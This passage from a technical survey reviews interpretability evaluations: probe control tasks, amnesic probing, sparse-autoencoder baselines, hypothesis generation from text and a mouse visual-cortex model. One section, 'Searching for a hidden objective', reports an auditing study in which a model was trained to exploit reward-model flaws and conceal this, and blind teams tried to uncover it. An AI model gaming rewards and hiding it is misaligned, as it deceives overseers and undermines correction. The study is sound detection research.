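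Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "run" was assigned the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Like the real tags, the random tags depend on the word. Similarly, the comparison label for a drifting recording has to drift too.

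They define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

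A score of 92.8% on random tags means that ELMo's activations identify the word and that the probe can memorize a separate tag for most words, not that ELMo encodes the random tags. Such a probe could do well on the real tags in the same way, because many words nearly always have the same tag, but the control doesn't show that it did.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. They also ran ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any context, through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the trained layers.

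The untrained network still had a selectivity of 20.6. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even when they do, the information may come from the word embeddings rather than from anything the network computed from context.

Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it by returning the tag each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. High selectivity makes it unlikely that memorizing words explains the whole result, but it is not evidence that the network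 uses the property.

### Removing the information that a probe reads

To test use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model got worse at its task. They trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the direction of its weights. For a single weight vector $w$ of length one, this replaces $x$ by

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w$$

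They then trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated this until classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues deleted directions from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, just before its word-prediction layer. Since any large deletion can do damage, they compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

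| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

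The evidence is clearest for parts of speech, where removing the property did far more damage than removing random directions. A probe could detect phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did slightly more damage than the random control, but the effect was still small.

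They also conclude that syntactic relations matter, but their evidence for this is weak. The procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When words were hidden, both deletions reduced accuracy to 4.67%.

In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy mostly recovered, except for syntactic relations, where the deletion had probably removed other information too.

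Probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal ($p = 0.87$), but with six properties the test could have detected only a very strong correlation.

A probe's weights are decoding weights, so deleting their direction from the activity can remove more than the property. In the two-neuron example with $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the first classifier has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$. Deleting that direction leaves both neurons at $n + s/2$, which still predicts $s$, so the second round deletes the only remaining direction and removes $n$ along with $s$.

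*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the same overall results with the original procedure and proposes two more precise procedures. Mean projection deletes the differences between class means. In the example, this deletes neuron 1 and keeps $n$ in neuron 2. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that stops linear classifiers from predicting the label. In the example, it subtracts $s$ from neuron 1, which leaves both neurons at $n$.

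If removing a property does more damage than the random control, a general loss of dimensions can't fully explain the damage. If removing it does no damage, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may have used the property earlier or may decode it nonlinearly.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to ask the same question about a probe for whether statements are true. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. However, a latent can point in almost the same direction as the probe and still contribute little to its score because it is rarely active. When they also took activity into account in choosing which latents to remove, behaviour changed in 17.6% of cases. The probe therefore did contain information about what the model uses, but its weights alone were not enough to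 identify it well. Even the better selection left behaviour unchanged in most cases, possibly because other latents carried the same information.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

For SAEs, the corresponding control is to randomize the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained top-k SAEs on the activations. They kept the trained word embeddings in some versions and randomized them in others.

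A language model was shown some texts that activate a latent and wrote a description of it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the latent. The latent was scored on these judgments. For the largest model tested, the AUC was similar for trained and random networks.

The score can detect a complete lack of structure. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network new random vectors at every word, so that two occurrences of "Paris" had unrelated vectors. The AUC then fell close to chance.

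A random network still receives ordinary text, and this probably explains much of the result. If the input is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Az$, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WA)z$$

The concepts have new directions, but $z$ is as sparse as before. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Paris" in a network that has learned nothing about Paris, and the latent's description will be accurate. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect dominates in language models.

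They did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $i$, among the texts that activate it most. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it tended to stay lower. But high entropy alone does not show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the latents from the random-vector control had high entropy and no clear meaning.

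Interpretability scores can also distinguish trained networks from random ones in some settings. An earlier study of one-layer language models found a clear difference, and random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low. SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a chess concept such as a fork need not be sparse in the input, whereas many words are rare.

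If a trained network scores clearly higher than its random version, the structure of the text and the network's design can't fully explain the score. If the scores are equal, the trained network may still have abstract latents that don't raise its score.

### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They first simulated 3,200 concepts that shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and sparsity.

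When the concepts' frequencies ranged from about 6% of examples to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, and the top-k design recovered 43%. Because of the spread in frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for roughly 55% of the variance. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common concepts, which helps explain how a reconstruction can look good when most concepts are missing.

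This is a severe test because, by the compressed-sensing estimate $k\ln(n/k)$, nonlinear recovery needs about 100 dimensions here, which leaves no margin. But the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common, so the task was possible. In the same condition, the other three designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three partly random versions. One had random dictionary directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In the third, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

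The sparse probing test was to predict a concept from the single best latent. The causal editing test was to change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there. The editing score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The table gives results for one design, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of examples.

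| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's summary, trained SAEs score 0.90 on interpretability against 0.87 for the baselines, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. This comparison makes the baselines look somewhat better than any one of them was, because the probing score comes from the SAE with random directions and the editing score from the SAE with directions near their random starting values.

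The second control is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. The latent's encoder is also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept is extremely unlikely to lie within the allowed range of any latent, but a latent can be useful without matching a concept exactly. Fully random directions are a stricter control, and with them the editing score fell most of the way to 0.5.

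In their own statistical tests, trained SAEs also beat the baselines more often than the summary suggests. Across two models and several layers and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a baseline needed only a low score to match them.

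Of these measures, only explained variance separated trained from partly random SAEs every time, but in the simulation it was high even for SAEs that had missed most concepts. So neither good reconstruction nor a small advantage in probing is enough to show that latents match the network's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several random seeds if possible, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. A clear gap shows that a large random dictionary or a random encoder would not have done as well.

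### Agreement across seeds and sizes

If an SAE finds a network's true concepts, retraining it from different random weights should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three language models. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs were less consistent across seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

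Agreement between SAEs can be low even when the unshared latents are real. If the layer had about 440,000 true concepts and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would also share about 30%. SAEs trained with the same objective can also have the same errors, so agreement doesn't prove that the shared latents are correct. For example, Makelov and colleagues found that the latents for a name's position split in similar ways across runs. A latent that reappears with new seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it could still be a product of the objective.

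The number of latents also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. Latents that lowered the error carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while those that raised it mostly duplicated information it already had.

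Latents whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in the SAE with 768 latents, including one that responded to "make sure". Smaller SAEs therefore miss some information altogether.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one "blue square" latent than for separate "blue" and "square" latents, even though describing colour and shape separately is simpler.

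To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with "E", among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts do not fully account for the original latents.

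A latent that appears in SAEs of several sizes is not just a result of one choice of dictionary size. A latent that appears only in a large SAE may represent a rare concept or a combination of common ones. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

### Limiting false discoveries

With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each latent with a knockoff, an artificial counterpart. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but contains no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide.

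Enkhbayar fitted a classifier to the latents and their knockoffs together and computed

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. The method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

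$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries, on average over repeated experiments.

The test used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored lower than their knockoffs by at least the margin required for selection.

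Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents tested carry no relevant signal goes too far, because the method controls false discoveries but not missed ones. It can also reject a latent that predicts sentiment well if other latents carry the same information, as they might after over-splitting.

The guarantee depends on knockoffs that imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, whereas SAE latents are never negative and usually zero. The classifier may treat knockoffs and latents differently for that reason alone, so the true share of false discoveries could exceed 10%.

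When their assumptions hold, knockoffs limit how many latents are selected because of chance correlations or because they stand in for other latents in the test. They do not test whether the network uses a latent or whether it learned the concept during training. A latent for the word "terrible" in a random network could be selected, because the word predicts a negative review regardless of what the network has learned.

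## Finding concepts nobody had labelled

Random labels, random networks and knockoffs help to rule out false findings, but they don't test whether an unsupervised method can find something nobody thought to look for, which is its main attraction. SCA did this in motor cortex when it found factors that were active just before a monkey stopped pedalling. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good at this kind of discovery, and that the poor results of SAEs come from other kinds of tasks.

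### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. A researcher who asks whether a text mentions dogs has already chosen the concept, whereas one who asks what makes people click on a headline is looking for a concept as the answer. That answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, but it still counts as unknown if the researcher could not have identified it as the answer in advance.

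They sort the published results like this:

| Task | Concept | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting labelled concepts | Known | No better than simple baselines, or worse |
| Steering a model to write about a given concept | Known | Worse than prompting or fine-tuning |
| Making a model unlearn a topic | Known | Negative |
| Finding what predicts clicks or party membership | Unknown | More significant findings than other methods |
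| Tracing how a model plans a rhyme | Unknown | Latents suggested a mechanism that interventions supported |

In the rhyme example, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the alternatives to SAEs. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, and there are many direct ways to build a detector for a named concept. Those methods are less suited to listing candidate concepts.

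An unreliable latent also does less harm when it is used to discover a concept than when it is used as a detector. Once someone has put the latent's concept into words, a person or a language model can label the texts for it and test the concept without using the latent again, whereas a detector continues to rely on the latent.

### Exceptions on both sides

The division fits the results in the table, but it rests on few successes. One of the two main successes, the study of clicks and party membership, is by the same five people who wrote *Position*. The two groups of tasks also had different competitors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the concept.

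Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have produced positive results with known concepts, including unlearning in image generators and steering with carefully selected latents. The OpenAI results on restricted content are another, weaker exception.

Missed concepts are a bigger problem for their position. SAEs missed most of the repeated names in GPT-2 Small and most of the rarer concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' simulations. Researchers noticed these gaps because they had labels or knew the true concepts. Someone exploring without labels would have seen a list of readable latents and no sign of what was missing.

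An accurate latent may reflect only the words in the text, as with the random networks. That is fine if the aim is to learn what distinguishes popular headlines, but a claim about how a model works needs evidence that the model uses the latent.

### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, studied what distinguishes headlines that people click on. Their data came from the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article. For each article, they paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates. They used 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for testing, with no headline in both the training and test sets.

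The method, called HypotheSAEs, has three steps. In the first, which is unsupervised, an existing model turns each headline into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and top-k SAEs decompose the embeddings. For headlines, Movva and colleagues combined an SAE with 256 latents and one with 32 to get both specific and general concepts. These SAEs have far fewer latents than those for language models because they only have to describe headlines.

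The second step selects latents that predict the target. For a numerical target $y$, such as a restaurant rating, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

where $Z$ holds the latent values for $N$ texts and $\beta$ has one weight per latent. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and a search over $\lambda$ finds the value that leaves the desired number of latents, here 20. For a yes-or-no target, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. For headline pairs, the predictors are the differences between the two headlines' latent values.

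In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes what distinguishes them. It does this three times. A smaller model uses each description to classify 200 texts, and the description with the highest $F_1$ becomes the hypothesis. One result was that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked.

A description can fit its latent imperfectly, so it may predict the target less well than the latent does. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Let $S$ be the difference in the average target between texts with and without a property, for a target between 0 and 1. Then

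$$S_{\text{description}} \ge S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(q_{\text{description}},\,q_{\text{latent}})}$$

where each $q$ is the share of texts without the property. If a latent has $S = 0.16$, both precision and recall are at least 0.8, and both properties are absent from 95% of texts, the loss could be as large as $0.2/0.95 \approx 0.21$. The bound then doesn't guarantee that the description predicts anything. Few of the headline hypotheses had an $S$ above 0.16, so the evidence for them has to come from new data.

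### The test on held-out texts

For the final test, which did not use the SAE, a language model labelled every held-out text for each of the 20 descriptions. Movva and colleagues then regressed the target on all 20 labels together. They counted a hypothesis as significant if $p$ was below $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, to allow for the 20 tests.

They repeated the procedure on Yelp restaurant reviews, with the star rating as the target, and on speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, with the speaker's party as the target. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. The table shows how many of 20 hypotheses were significant, followed by how well all 20 together predicted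 the target.

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp ($R^2$) | Congress (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

Because of their cost, NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training examples, far fewer than HypotheSAEs used for Yelp and Congress. This difference can't explain the results on the headlines dataset, where every method could use the full training set and the gap in significant hypotheses was largest.

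The counts overstate the number of separate discoveries, because several of the significant Yelp hypotheses are versions of "the staff were rude". In the Congress data, a significant hypothesis about economic growth had an $S$ of only 0.01. However, HypoGeniC's slightly better prediction of Yelp ratings came partly from hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall experience.

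Hypotheses that add to what experts had already found are better evidence of discovery. Earlier researchers had compiled 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, which alone predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The gain may be slightly inflated, since Movva and colleagues appear to have selected the 33 using the same texts on which they measured it.

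To test what the method missed, they used Wikipedia articles and congressional bills with known topics. They marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and checked whether the method recovered the five separately. The SAE method did better than the alternatives, but its recovery was far from complete. Its average $F_1$ between true and recovered topics was 0.58 for Wikipedia and 0.67 for the bills, compared with 0.48 and 0.65 for BERTopic. It found episodes of *The Simpsons* almost perfectly, but narrowed "roads in the northeastern United States" to roads in New York State.

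### Labels return

Only the SAE training in HypotheSAEs is unsupervised. The method then uses labels to select latents and test hypotheses. Movva and colleagues also used labels to choose the SAE's size and sparsity, based on how well a few of its latents predicted the target on validation data. The probes of Kantamneni and colleagues relied on labels in much the same way, but HypotheSAEs produces a sentence that someone can test.

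Describing a latent also requires judgement. On Wikipedia, descriptions based on texts from the top tenth of a latent's activations were too narrow, such as "Napoleon" for a latent that responded to European leaders. Movva and colleagues widened the range until the descriptions were about as broad as the dataset's topics. In a real search for unknown concepts, nobody knows how broad the descriptions should be.

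The selection step is a regression, so it can also suffer from omitted-variable bias. The strongest Republican marker among the Congress hypotheses was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in that Congress, so the phrase may reflect who ran the sessions rather than what the parties believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses such cases by letting researchers add known variables at the selection step, though they still have to think of the variables themselves.

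Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks between two headlines can be attributed to their wording. But the wording may differ in several ways at once, and the experiment did not vary surprise by itself.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) separates discovery from testing more strictly. Its candidate concepts come from an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, so they can't depend on chance patterns in the data of interest. It then applies formal statistical tests to many concepts in those data. The label can also be the source of a text. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the outputs of different language models and reports that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions.

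### A large dictionary and a few examples

A general-purpose dictionary needs many more latents than a dictionary for headlines. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's publicly released language model. They found latents for many concepts, including famous people, errors in code, deception and sycophancy. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, though the SAEs had been trained only on text. Not all latents generalize like this, since the "living room" latent in Gemma failed in French.

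Such a dictionary could be useful when a researcher has only a few examples of a concept. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and a concept adds a vector of length 5. With five positive and five negative examples, the difference of class means equals the true vector plus an error of length about 20. Its cosine with the true direction is only about 0.24, and it would detect the concept with an AUC of about 0.80.

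Suppose the researcher has a million candidate directions, one of which is correct, and picks the one most aligned with the difference of means. The correct direction scores about 5 and the best of the unrelated ones about 3.1, so the researcher will almost always pick the correct one and get a nearly perfect detector from the same ten examples.

The calculation assumes that the dictionary contains the right direction. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with as few as two training texts and found no meaningful gain. Their dictionaries may have lacked good matches for many concepts, or the noise may have been concentrated in a few dimensions, which makes direct estimation easier.

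Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are incomplete. Around 65% of the latents in the largest one never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, and rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries. They also say that the field lacks rigorous methods for checking whether latents capture the model's computations. A latent for lying could reflect knowledge about lies, so finding one does not show that the model lies.

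### Searching for a hidden objective

A safety researcher may need to find a problem in a model without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, turned this into an exercise at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate.

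They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide this. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had developed a general tendency to do whatever it had learned reward models favour. Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

| Team | Access | Time until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
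|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found in over 14 hours | Over 70 |

The researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active latents. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher found one that responded to the invented documents. Team 2 combined SAEs with attacks that wrote the start of the model's answer for it. Team 3 used such attacks to uncover terms like "reward model", and was about to search the training data for those terms when another clue led the team to the documents.

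The times are weak evidence for SAEs. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, and the organizers split it after one member found the documents before most of the others were awake. Team 1's time is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Access to the training data separated success from failure more clearly than access to SAEs did.

Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler method could have replaced team 1's search. They used a small, freely available embedding model to rank the training documents by their similarity to the same sentence. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the model under investigation, so team 1's result may not have revealed anything hidden inside it.

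SAEs did better with other starting points. Given an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, similarity search usually failed, but inspecting the active latents could still work. Marks and colleagues also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the 83 latents active there more than 90% of the time, two were about reward-model flaws. However, they thought of this test only after seeing such a latent, and they already knew the answer.

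They conclude that SAEs can help in principle and that more blind exercises are needed. The task may also have been unusually easy, because documents in the training data stated the secret outright. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar model that others can use for such tests.

The exercise complicates the division between known and unknown concepts. The teams didn't know the objective, yet a simple baseline matched the most impressive SAE result, as simple baselines had in detection. SAEs may help when the concept is unknown, but they won't necessarily do better than simpler methods.

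### A model of mouse visual cortex

Researchers can also use SAEs to find structure in models trained on brain recordings. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The SAE used 192 latents to decompose the 64-number vectors from which POYO+ makes its predictions. The latents therefore describe the model's summary of the recordings, not the population activity itself.

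The analysis focused on recordings in which the mice saw striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five flicker rates. POYO+ identified direction and flicker rate with about 45% accuracy each, compared with chance levels of 12.5% for direction and 20% for flicker rate. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original vectors, accuracy stayed above 40% for both.

The latents were more selective than the original 64 numbers. A typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker, compared with 90% for a typical original number. Some of this selectivity arises because a top-k SAE forces most latents to be zero at any moment. A random dictionary with the same sparsity would show how much of it does. The measure used the directions and flicker rates that POYO+ predicted, not the ones the mice saw, so it describes how latents relate to the model's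 output.

Other latents distinguished recordings of two types of inhibitory neuron, Vip and Sst, although nobody had trained POYO+ to identify them. Freeman and colleagues checked this against the known finding that Vip neurons are more selective for direction than Sst neurons. The corresponding latents differed in the expected way in all eight SAEs the team compared. This is useful outside evidence, but the eight SAEs were applied to the same transformer, so they are not eight independent confirmations.

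They also set selected latents to zero. Removing latents tuned to one direction mainly reduced accuracy for that direction. Removing latents associated with Sst neurons lowered the accuracy of identifying Sst neurons from 0.73 to 0.56 and left Vip accuracy unaffected. Sst accuracy did not fall further partly because some latents carried information about both types. These selective effects show that the information is partly separated across latents. They don't show that POYO+ uses cell type to predict what the mouse sees, because the cell-type test measured only how well a classifier could identify the type.

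The study shows that an SAE can recover familiar variables from a model of neural data, but all the variables in the study already had labels. Finding an unlabelled variable would mean starting with a latent that matches none of these labels, proposing what it represents, and testing that proposal in new recordings.
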